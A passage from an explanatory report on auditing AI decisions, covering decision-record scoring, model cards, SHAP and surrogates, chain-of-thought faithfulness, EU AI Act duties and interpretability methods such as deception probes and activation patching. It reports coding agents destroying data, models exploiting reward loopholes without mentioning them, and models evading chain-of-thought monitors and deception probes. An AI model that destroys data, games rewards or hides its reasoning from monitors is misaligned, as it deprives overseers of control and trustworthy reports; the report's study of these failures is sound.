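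Two other incidents got the same verdicts. In one, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure of an online course, including two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator later restored from backups. In the other, a user reported that the coding tool Cursor had issued a command to delete their files. In all of these incidents the destructive action is on record, but an auditor cannot determine which rule permitted it.

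Every case receives the point for reasoning, although the records contain no evidence of what happened inside the model. In place of that evidence, the software uses what Solozobov calls the authorisation envelope, meaning the inputs the model had, the constraints on it and the outputs available to it. The point adds a seventh, or 14.3 percentage points, to every completeness score. Without it, the Replit incident would score 42.9%.

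Solozobov defends the substitution by arguing that reconstructing a model's reasoning confuses governance with explainability, and that the right question is whether the step stayed within its authorisation. This is persuasive for the deleted database, because we don't need to know why the assistant deleted it to conclude that it should not have had the power to. It is less persuasive for the refused applicant. The bank had authorised the model to score applicants and the agent to refuse them, and the complaint is that the model used a forbidden attribute in its scoring. Solozobov does concede that an opaque property can count towards a higher grade only as a record of authorisation, not as an explanation.

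The grades form a scale of five levels.

| Level | How the organisation answers a question about a decision | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Staff piece records together after a challenge | Days to weeks |
| 2. Process-attested | Staff work from model cards, control documents and committee records | Hours to days |
| 3. Property-instrumented | The system captures the named properties as it runs | Minutes to hours |
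| 4. Sufficiency-tested | The organisation has also tested its records against a set of questions | |
| 5. Continuously attested | The organisation also monitors the records and gets an alarm when they fall short, including after retraining | |

An organisation can be at level 4 for actor identity and level 2 for policy basis. Its overall level is its lowest level on any property the auditor asks about, so a strong result on one property cannot hide a gap in another. This is close to an evidence level as this report uses the term, but it applies to claims about what a system did and under whose authority.

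Solozobov tried the software on 140 invented scenarios, 120 with agents and 20 with a conventional rule-based system, and got the following average completeness.

| Type of system | Within one monitored platform | Across several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents working together | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Conventional system | 100% | not applicable |

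Human approvals seem to help because each one ties an action to a named person, while authority gets harder to trace as agents pass work to one another. Solozobov also compared the software's verdicts with those of a reviewer who accepts any well-formed log as sufficient. That reviewer would always accept an agent's execution record as showing who acted and on whose authority, but the software found full evidence of this in only 19.3% of scenarios.

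These percentages don't apply to real deployments. Solozobov wrote both the program that generates the scenarios and the program that grades them, so the results partly reproduce the theory behind both. Nobody else judged whether the verdicts were right, and the value of 0.5 for partial evidence is uncalibrated. Solozobov calls the exercise a feasibility test and plans a separate benchmark. The ordering of the systems is plausible, but the score has little to do with internals, since even the conventional system's 100% includes a full point for reasoning that nobody inspected.

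### What a model card can establish

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limitations. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Both are outside-the-box evidence and can contain facts that querying the model would not reveal, such as where the training data came from.

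Until somebody checks it, a card is a statement by an interested party. The software firm wants to sell its scoring model, and even scrupulous staff can be mistaken about what a trained model does. Suppose its card reads, "The model does not use postcodes." The firm might mean any of these:

- The training data had no postcode column. An auditor can check this by looking at the data.
- The firm varied the postcode in tests and saw no change in the score. An auditor can rerun the tests.
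- Nothing in the trained model works as a substitute for the postcode. Neither the card nor the tests can establish this, because it is an absence claim about internals.

The toy model receives the district as a separate number. A firm that had removed the postcode column could truthfully write the sentence and still sell a model that penalises the district.

An auditor can get stronger evidence for some of a card's statements by asking for the record behind each one, comparing the version number on the card with the one in the bank's logs, and repeating a sample of the tests. Suppose the card reports 95% accuracy on 10,000 past applications. The auditor reruns 300 of them, chosen at random, and the model gets 285 right. The accuracy on the whole set is then probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 95%. This is decent evidence for that one number, but not for the rest of the card or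 for anything the firm left out.

A threat of punishment also makes a written statement more credible. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must draw up technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, provides for fines when a company supervised by the EU's AI Office gives the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A reply given under that threat deserves more weight than the same claim in a sales brochure, although fines deter lies better than they deter honest mistakes.

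### Explanations computed from outputs

Logs and cards don't explain why the model gave the refused applicant this score, which is the applicant's main question. Many tools produce an explanation after the fact for models that weren't designed to be understandable. Two of the best known are LIME, which builds a simple substitute model around one decision, and SHAP, which divides the output among the input features. Both have versions that work for any model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods treat the model as a black box and analyse only its inputs and outputs.

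An explanation built only from a model's responses to queries is therefore behavioural evidence. It can organise what the queries revealed, but it cannot contain more information about the internals than they did. Defenders of such explanations usually argue that good ones are still faithful to the model's computation. Faithfulness is different from agreement between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs, which is often called fidelity and is easier to measure.

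A surrogate model can score very high on fidelity and still omit the fact that matters most. The toy model's score is three times the income (in units of 10,000), minus 3 for anyone from the district, and the lender approves at 8 or above. Applicants therefore need an income of about 26,700 if they live outside the district and about 36,700 if they live in it. A surrogate that approves anyone who earns at least 26,700 differs from the model only for people in the district with incomes between the two thresholds. If 5% of applicants live in the district and 30% of those have such incomes, the surrogate matches the model for 98.5% of applicants. An auditor who saw that figure might accept the surrogate as an account of the model, although it leaves out the district.

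Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, raise a more general objection to surrogates. If a surrogate were completely faithful, they argue, the original model would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the surrogate. Any surrogate people need must therefore be unfaithful, or of unknown faithfulness. They are right that post-hoc explanations come without a guarantee, but they overlook that an approximation with a known error can be useful if the user knows where the errors fall. The surrogate above becomes informative once somebody breaks its errors down by district. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that these tools have secondary uses such as debugging, though their position paper concentrates on explanations meant to win users' trust.

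Feature attribution has a different weakness, which a small calculation shows. SHAP is built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The method starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in the output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. With two features, there are two orders.

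Let x1 be 1 if an applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 if they have a guarantor and 0 otherwise. The model f multiplies the inputs, f = x1·x2, and the model g takes the smaller one, g = min(x1, x2). An output of 1 means approval. An explanation of the approval of an applicant who has both compares the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0).

| Order | Credit to the job | Credit to the guarantor |
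|---|---|---|
| Job first, then guarantor | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 |
| Guarantor first, then job | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table for g is the same, because the product and the minimum of two numbers are equal when each number is 0 or 1. The explanation "job 0.5, guarantor 0.5" therefore fits both models, although f multiplies its inputs and g takes the smaller one. The functions can differ on other inputs, since f(0.5, 0.5) is 0.25 and g(0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. But if the inputs can only be 0 or 1, no method that relies only on outputs can distinguish the two computations.

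Shapley values can also fail to separate models that behave differently. A third model, h = (x1 + x2)/2, gives each feature a credit of 0.5 in both orders, so its explanation at (1, 1) is the same as for f and g. But if the applicant loses the guarantor, f and g drop to 0, while h drops only to 0.5. An applicant who learns that each feature contributed half therefore cannot tell what would happen without one of them.

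The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant who has a job but no guarantor, the guarantor gets all the credit for the same approval by f and the job gets none. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline, so an auditor who receives one should ask which baseline the firm used.

Attribution is still useful for measuring the effect of an input. For the refused applicant in the toy model, the Shapley values computed against an otherwise identical person from outside the district are 0 for income and −3 for the district. This is sound evidence that the district lowered the applicant's score, but it does not describe how the model computed that score.

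Explanations can be consistent without being faithful to the model. On a conventional classification task, Chaduvula and colleagues found that attribution methods ranked features stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a method that gave the same wrong ranking every time would also score 1. In their tests on agents, attribution could show which general behaviours were associated with success across many runs but, unlike the traces, could not reliably show which rule an agent had broken in a particular failed run.

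### The model's own account

A language model can also produce explanations in words. Many current models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is more reason to treat this text as evidence than a summary written afterwards, because the model takes the words it has already written as input when it produces the next ones, including the answer. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, some of the reasoning may have to happen in the text.

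A model could produce reasoning that sounds right but does not reflect how it reached its answer. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore describe reasoning traces as self-reports that can diverge from what caused the behaviour, and recommend comparing each stated intention with the logged action that followed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways agents fail, listing deficient audit trails under governance and after-the-fact rationalisation under transparency. A bank could keep perfect logs and still have an agent that rationalises its actions after the fact.

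Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding something that influences its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a loophole earned a high score without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

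At those rates, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a forbidden attribute is weak evidence that the attribute played no part. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the applicant's district did or did not influence the agent's decision. If the agent mentions the district 25% of the time when it had an influence and never when it didn't, then an explanation that omits the district lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to about 43%. Under the same assumptions, an explanation that mentions the district raises it to 100%.

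A different test gives much lower rates of unfaithfulness. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models argued fluently for "yes" both times, so at least one of their arguments must have been unsound. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, showed this pattern in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, in 0.04%.

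The same Claude model thus looks unfaithful in three-quarters of cases on one test and almost never on the other. The hint test includes only cases in which the researchers influenced the answer, while the contradiction test includes all the pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to rationalise. Developers who report a single percentage for "faithfulness" should therefore say which test they used. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

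Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model's stated reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing the reasoning out. In their experiments, models on such tasks could hide their intentions from a monitor that read the chain of thought, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about an elaborate plan than about a simple bias, such as one against a district, which a model can act on without writing out its reasoning. Some developers withhold the original text and provide only a summary, so an auditor may also have to check whether the summary is faithful to the chain of thought.

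All these tests examine behaviour. An auditor with access to outputs can refute an explanation by planting an influence that the model then fails to mention. Confirming that an explanation matches the computation requires intervening on the activations, which takes white-box access.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Unlike the Decision Evidence Maturity Model, the EU's AI Act is binding law, but four of its articles relevant to these artifacts set no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. These articles concern high-risk systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness.

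| Article | Main requirement | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Log |
| 13 | The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions | Document |
| 14(4)(c) | The people who oversee the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available | Explanation for the overseer |
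| 86 | A person affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation from the deployer | Explanation for the applicant |

Article 12 covers the logging of events. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the input that led to a match. A bank could comply without storing anything about its model's activations. Solozobov points out that the Act also sets no numerical threshold for how complete a record must be.

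Article 14 comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because nobody can interpret an output correctly from a misleading explanation. An employee who relied on the 98.5% surrogate could not explain the refusal, because by that rule the applicant's income of 30,000 is enough for a loan. But the article doesn't specify how to test an interpretation tool or how often it may be wrong. Technical standards could later supply such a test, though their delay is one reason the EU gave for postponing these rules.

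*Article 86* entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Annex covers uses such as recruitment and lending, but the right does not extend to its entry on critical infrastructure. A bank might argue that "the model scored you 6, and we lend at 8" describes the role of the system. It is for the courts to decide whether an explanation that omits the district gives the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide the explanation, but may know no more about the model than the applicant does.

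The amending regulation of July 2026, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the wording of all four articles but changed the dates of application. Articles 12 to 14 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and adds that they are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. For Annex I products, the Commission can also limit some requirements, including Articles 12 to 14, where other EU legislation protects people at least equally well.

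Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it kept the general application date of 2 August 2026 and formally applies already. Its practical effect is less clear, because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. As an exception, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, a private bank that put its scoring model into service in 2025 and never significantly changed it would owe the refused applicant no explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027.

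## White-box methods and the grading of mechanistic findings

Auditors can use several methods to check an explanation against the computation behind it, which need different kinds of access and support different claims.

| Method | What the investigator does | Minimum access | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits a small classifier that predicts a property from activations | Read activations | The activations contain information about the property |
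| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to rewrite activations as a few active features | Read activations, in bulk | These features are candidates for the concepts the model uses |
| Ablation | Removes a component's contribution and reruns the model | Read and alter activations | The behaviour depends on the component |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Read and alter activations | The component carries the difference between the two inputs |
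| Comparison of versions | Runs the same inputs through the model before and after some training | Read activations of both versions | The training changed this part of the model |

Methods that only read activations need grey-box access, and those that alter them need white-box access or an equivalent interface.

### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, the investigator runs the model on many inputs whose relevant property is already known, such as applicants whose district is on file, and records the activations at one layer. They then fit one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. For a new activation h, the probe estimates the probability that the property is present as

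p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is the list of fitted weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, the investigator tests the probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

A real layer has thousands of numbers, so a probe has thousands of weights and can learn patterns that have little to do with how the model works. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed fitting another probe to arbitrary labels as a check. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result is weak evidence about the model. Another useful check is to train a classifier on the text alone. If it matches the probe, the auditor did not need the activations. A probe that passes both checks still supports only an association, as the district probe in the toy model did.

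### Probes for deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known probes for a safety property in 2025. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same factual statements twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They trained a probe to infer from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens (words or word fragments) of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. They tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

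The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still thought this too weak for a robust defence against deception.

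Deception may be rare, in which case even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them will find 9 or 10, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it will also flag about 100 honest responses, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses will be deceptive.

Later work found that the scores depend heavily on how closely the test data resemble the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B and reported an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. On a set where the model knows the truth but is pressured to say otherwise, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. The activations did contain the information needed to separate honest from deceptive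 responses, since probes trained on each set separately scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. Picking the best wording for each set raised the average to 0.797, which is an upper limit because the researchers picked after seeing the results.

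The same pattern appears in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which tests three kinds of deception in the Gemma 3 models. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies about facts | Tested on deceptive role-play | Tested on answers that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies about facts | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
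| Deceptive role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Probes trained on plain text also failed when the model answered in an unusual style, such as a pirate's. Adding four such styles to the training data fixed this, and the probes then scored about 0.98 on average on four styles they had not seen. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data, not from a limit of probes themselves.

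Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and given the right answer. The probes scored these examples as highly as the real lies. They may therefore detect an intention to deceive, or only an instruction to deceive, so an auditor looking for a model that deceives without instructions cannot assume that the same probes will work.

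Good transfer can be misleading for the same reason. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had a perfect AUROC on lies about another, but the lies about every subject followed the same template. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on the model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, probes from earlier work failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds of falsehood in that study did well on all of them. A broad probe therefore seems possible for known types of deception, but this is of little help to an auditor who does not know which type to expect.

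A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at the thresholds that matter in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. These false alarm rates are per turn. If one flagged turn is enough to raise an alarm and turns are independent, an honest run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of a false alarm even at the 1% rate. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processed recorded runs of Google's Gemini, so the result is evidence about what can be detected in a transcript from a second model's activations, not about Gemini's internals.

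### Sparse autoencoders

Investigators can only use a probe to look for a property they already have in mind and can label, whereas they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for candidate concepts without labels. SAEs are a response to polysemanticity, which can arise when a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers.

Suppose a model represents three concepts in a layer with two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An input that involves only the second concept has the activation (−0.5, 0.87). The first number is also −0.5 for the third concept, so that number alone cannot distinguish the two concepts. An SAE has one feature for each direction. To compute a feature's strength, it multiplies the activation and the direction number by number, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with 0. Here the strengths are 0, 1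 and 0, and multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives back (−0.5, 0.87).

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. The SAE learns them from a very large number of recorded activations by minimising

|x − x̂|² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, f1, f2 and so on are the strengths, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. The penalty is needed because several descriptions can reconstruct the activation equally well. Strengths of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.2 also give (−0.5, 0.87), but they add up to 1.6 instead of 1, so the SAE prefers the description with a single active feature.

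The investigator then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "applicant from the district". The name is a hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction, sparsity and good automated labels provide little evidence about the structure a model has learned. An inactive feature is also not evidence that its concept is absent. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* of feature absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept. For instance, if one street in the district had its own feature, the district feature might stay at 0 for people who live on that street.

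SAEs have also done worse than simpler tools in direct comparisons. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 models and for steering the models towards those concepts. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Taking the difference between the average activations with and without a concept detected it better, and prompting steered the models better. In the same year, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, including on new kinds of data, while probes built on SAE features generalised distinctly worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

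These comparisons are unfavourable for SAEs as detectors of known concepts, where labelled examples exist and a probe can use them directly. They leave open how useful SAEs are for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to label, which is closer to an auditor's task when looking for a hidden objective. Still, a claim that rests on SAE features needs a comparison with a simple baseline. Reproducibility is another problem. Lee and colleagues compared common methods and judged that probing meets this standard but SAEs do not.

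### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the effect on the output. The later layers still need a value from the component, so the investigator has to choose a replacement. In the toy lending model, layer 1 adds 1 to the refused applicant's stream, and the final score is 6.

| Type of ablation | What replaces layer 1's contribution | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, its actual value | 6 |
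| Zero ablation | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mean ablation | 2.9, the average over all applicants | 8.85 |
| Resample ablation | 5, its value for another applicant | 12 |

The average is 2.9 if the mean income is 30,000 and 5% of applicants live in the district. The other applicant in the last row earns 50,000 and lives outside the district. A real study would repeat the substitution with many applicants.

Zero ablation of layer 1 lowers the applicant's score, which suggests that the layer helps the applicant. Mean ablation raises the score above the threshold of 8, which suggests that the layer is the reason for the refusal. Both conclusions are right because layer 1 adds to this applicant's score, but less than it adds to the average applicant's. An ablation result is therefore incomplete without the name of the method, just as a Shapley value is without its baseline.

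The investigator should also ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. Removing any part of a model may harm its performance, so removing the suspected components has to have a larger effect than removing the random ones.

### Activation patching

Activation patching makes a more targeted change. A standard test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good language model completes with "Mary". The investigator follows these steps:

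1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save its activations. Measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Suppose it is 3.0.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". Suppose the logit difference is now −1.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with its saved value from the clean run. Suppose the difference is now 2.0.
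4. Calculate how much of the gap between the two runs this restored.

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

Lan and colleagues describe a common version of the score that leaves out the division and would be 3.0 here. This version is hard to compare across prompts, because a gain of 3.0 would be only a quarter of the gap on a prompt where the gap is 12.

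A component's recovery score depends on how it combines with other components, so a recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the component contributes 75% of the effect. Suppose two components each send a signal of 0 or 1, with both signals at 1 in the clean run and both at 0 in the corrupted run. If the output requires both signals, patching either component alone into the corrupted run recovers nothing. If the output requires only one, patching either component recovers everything, and their scores add up to 2. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one gives the opposite results, because changing either signal to 0 destroys the output when both are required and has no effect when one is enough. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Lan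 and colleagues add that the choice of corrupted prompt can change the outcome, and that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change which components appear most important.

Researchers use these tests to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) defines a circuit as complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating all the relevant components, and as faithful if performance survives the ablation of everything outside it. This faithfulness is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour on its own even if researchers misunderstand how.

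### Comparing a model before and after training

An investigator with two versions of a model can compare them to see what the training between them changed. Suppose an earlier version of the lending model had a weight of 0 for the district in layer 1, and the current one has −2. For the refused applicant, the stream after layer 1 is (6, 1) in the earlier version and (4, 1) in the current one. The first value drops by 2 for everyone from the district and for nobody else, so the training between the versions introduced the penalty.

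In a real model, further training shifts most weights slightly, and a list of changed weights is hard to interpret. Investigators therefore often run the same inputs through the versions from before and after that training and average the differences in activations. They can test this average difference by adding it to the earlier version's activations and checking whether it then behaves like the later one. They can also train a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, on both versions at once to find features that seem to belong to only one of them.

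*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods much better in base models, which have learned only to continue text, than in the chat models made from them. This suggests that the later training separated sycophancy from other forms of untruth inside the model.

Comparing a model with an earlier version supports claims about what changed between them. If the earlier version already penalised a district just as much, the difference would be zero, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model has no penalty. The auditor also needs the earlier version, which often only the developer has, and a reliable record of what happened between the two.

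### Five grades for a mechanistic claim

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for grading claims of the form "this component performs this computation in this model". It is a research proposal, not a published standard or law, and appears on a website last updated in May 2026. The pages on the framework name no author. The framework's grades are evidence levels because they apply to stated claims.

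The framework grades a claim on whether the claimed component is a coherent thing, whether the measurements are reliable, whether the experiments establish cause, whether the result holds elsewhere, and whether the description matches the evidence. The weakest of the five limits the grade, as in Solozobov's model for decision records. The requirements below come from Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page. To reach a grade, a claim must meet all of that grade's requirements and those of every lower grade.

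| Grade | Minimum evidence | What it takes to move up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined component, a testable prediction and a measurement | A controlled experiment showing that the behaviour needs the component | An SAE feature for nouns |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the component has a sizeable effect, larger than ablating random components | Evidence that the component is sufficient and specific, with consistent results and a reliable metric | A circuit for indirect objects |
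| 3. Mechanistically supported | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity under at least one method, repeated across prompts, methods or random seeds | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, on new prompts or model sizes | Three attention heads within that circuit |
| 4. Triangulated | At least two such methods agree, and the mechanism appears outside the original test conditions | A complete account of every part, with a new numerical prediction that proves correct | Induction heads |
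| 5. Validated within scope | The complete account, tested up to the edge of its stated scope | Nothing higher; researchers can only widen the scope | Modular addition in a one-layer model |

The example for the lowest grade is a feature in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The feature's direction closely matches one that a probe found for nouns (a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 is identical), and 18 of the 20 texts that activate it most are nouns in context. The feature might instead track how common a word is. For the claim that it represents nouns to reach the second grade, researchers would have to ablate the feature and show that this worsens the model's performance on tasks involving nouns more than ablating random features does.

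The third grade adds sufficiency and specificity because a component can easily pass a necessity test by accident. If every computation in a model passes through one component, ablating it harms all of them, even though it performs none in particular. Specificity means that the ablation harms the target behaviour much more than unrelated ones. The framework's example is a group of three attention heads (parallel units within an attention module) in GPT-2 Small that copy a name into the output. Their selectivity score in the example is 14.2, above the suggested threshold of 10. This score is better read as a sample entry than as a finding, because the framework's case study of the wider circuit lists specificity as untested.

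Repeating the same method with different settings does not count towards the fourth grade, since a flaw in the method would affect every repetition. The framework's example for this grade is the induction head, which, as the Transformer Circuits Thread explains, looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token, finds what followed it, and predicts the same continuation. If a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Dr". Researchers have found the same mechanism by studying attention patterns, weights, the moment in training when the ability appears, and other models, and by running ablations. If one of these methods were flawed, the others would still support the claim.

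The example for the highest grade is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

to get the sum from separate waves for the two inputs. The account explains every weight matrix and predicted a periodic pattern in the model's confidence, which later tests confirmed. The scope is a one-layer network that does one kind of arithmetic, so this grade is no evidence that researchers could explain a commercial model as completely.

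Two verdicts also fall outside the scale. "Underdetermined" applies when several accounts fit the evidence equally well. For example, one circuit that completes Python documentation might track which variable is which or might just copy from a fixed position, and researchers have not run the experiment that would distinguish the two. "Disconfirmed" applies when a prediction fails or a result turns out to be an artefact of the method.

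Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* page grades 13 published claims. Two are validated within scope, both about toy models, and one is triangulated. Seven are causally suggestive, and three are proposed, including the general claim that a probe's success means the model represents a property. None has the middle grade, which falls between triangulated and causally suggestive.

The framework is not yet consistent enough for an auditor to cite a grade without explaining it. Mechanistic Validity's page *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", the reverse of the order above, and states that no published paper has reached the highest grade. The *Verdicts* page lists a circuit for comparing years as mechanistically supported, but the case studies grade it one level lower. An auditor can still list which of the framework's requirements a finding has met.

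The grades also fit some of a regulator's questions badly. They suit a claim such as "this component penalises the district" better than an absence claim such as "no component uses postcodes", because even a fully validated account of one mechanism does not rule out another that uses them.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, which described how GPT-2 Small picks the right name. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that works in three stages. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

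To measure faithfulness, they ablated everything outside the circuit. The circuit alone produced an average logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* compares this evidence with the framework's criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablating individual heads lowers the logit difference, with random heads as a control | Pass, but depends on the ablation method |
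| Sufficiency | The circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit difference | Pass, but depends on the ablation method |
| Specificity | No test of whether ablating the circuit harms other tasks | Not tested |
| Consistency | The result holds for other names and a second sentence pattern, but nobody tested other random seeds or models | Partial |
| Reliability | No confidence interval for the 87% | Not reported |
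| Calibration | Nothing to show whether 87% is high or low | Not reported |

The overall grade is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". The circuit may well deserve the higher grade, but nobody can tell until the missing criteria are tested. This is the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, and the model is far smaller than current commercial ones, which shows how demanding the upper grades are.

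Both passes depend on the 87% faithfulness score, which depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each head outside the circuit with its average activation over similar sentences with three different names. This removes the information about the repeated name but keeps the general sentence structure. When Joseph Miller and colleagues tried other methods in 2024, the same circuit's faithfulness fell below 50%. Resample ablation replaces each ablated head's activation with one from a different sentence, which may disturb the model more than an average does.

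Each figure correctly measures how well the circuit works when the rest of the model is in a particular artificial state. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page on disconfirmed claims therefore treats sufficiency under resample ablation as disconfirmed, while the claim that the heads are necessary still stands. If an auditor wrote "this circuit accounts for 87% of the behaviour", the percentage would depend on both the circuit and the test.

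### Several circuits for one behaviour

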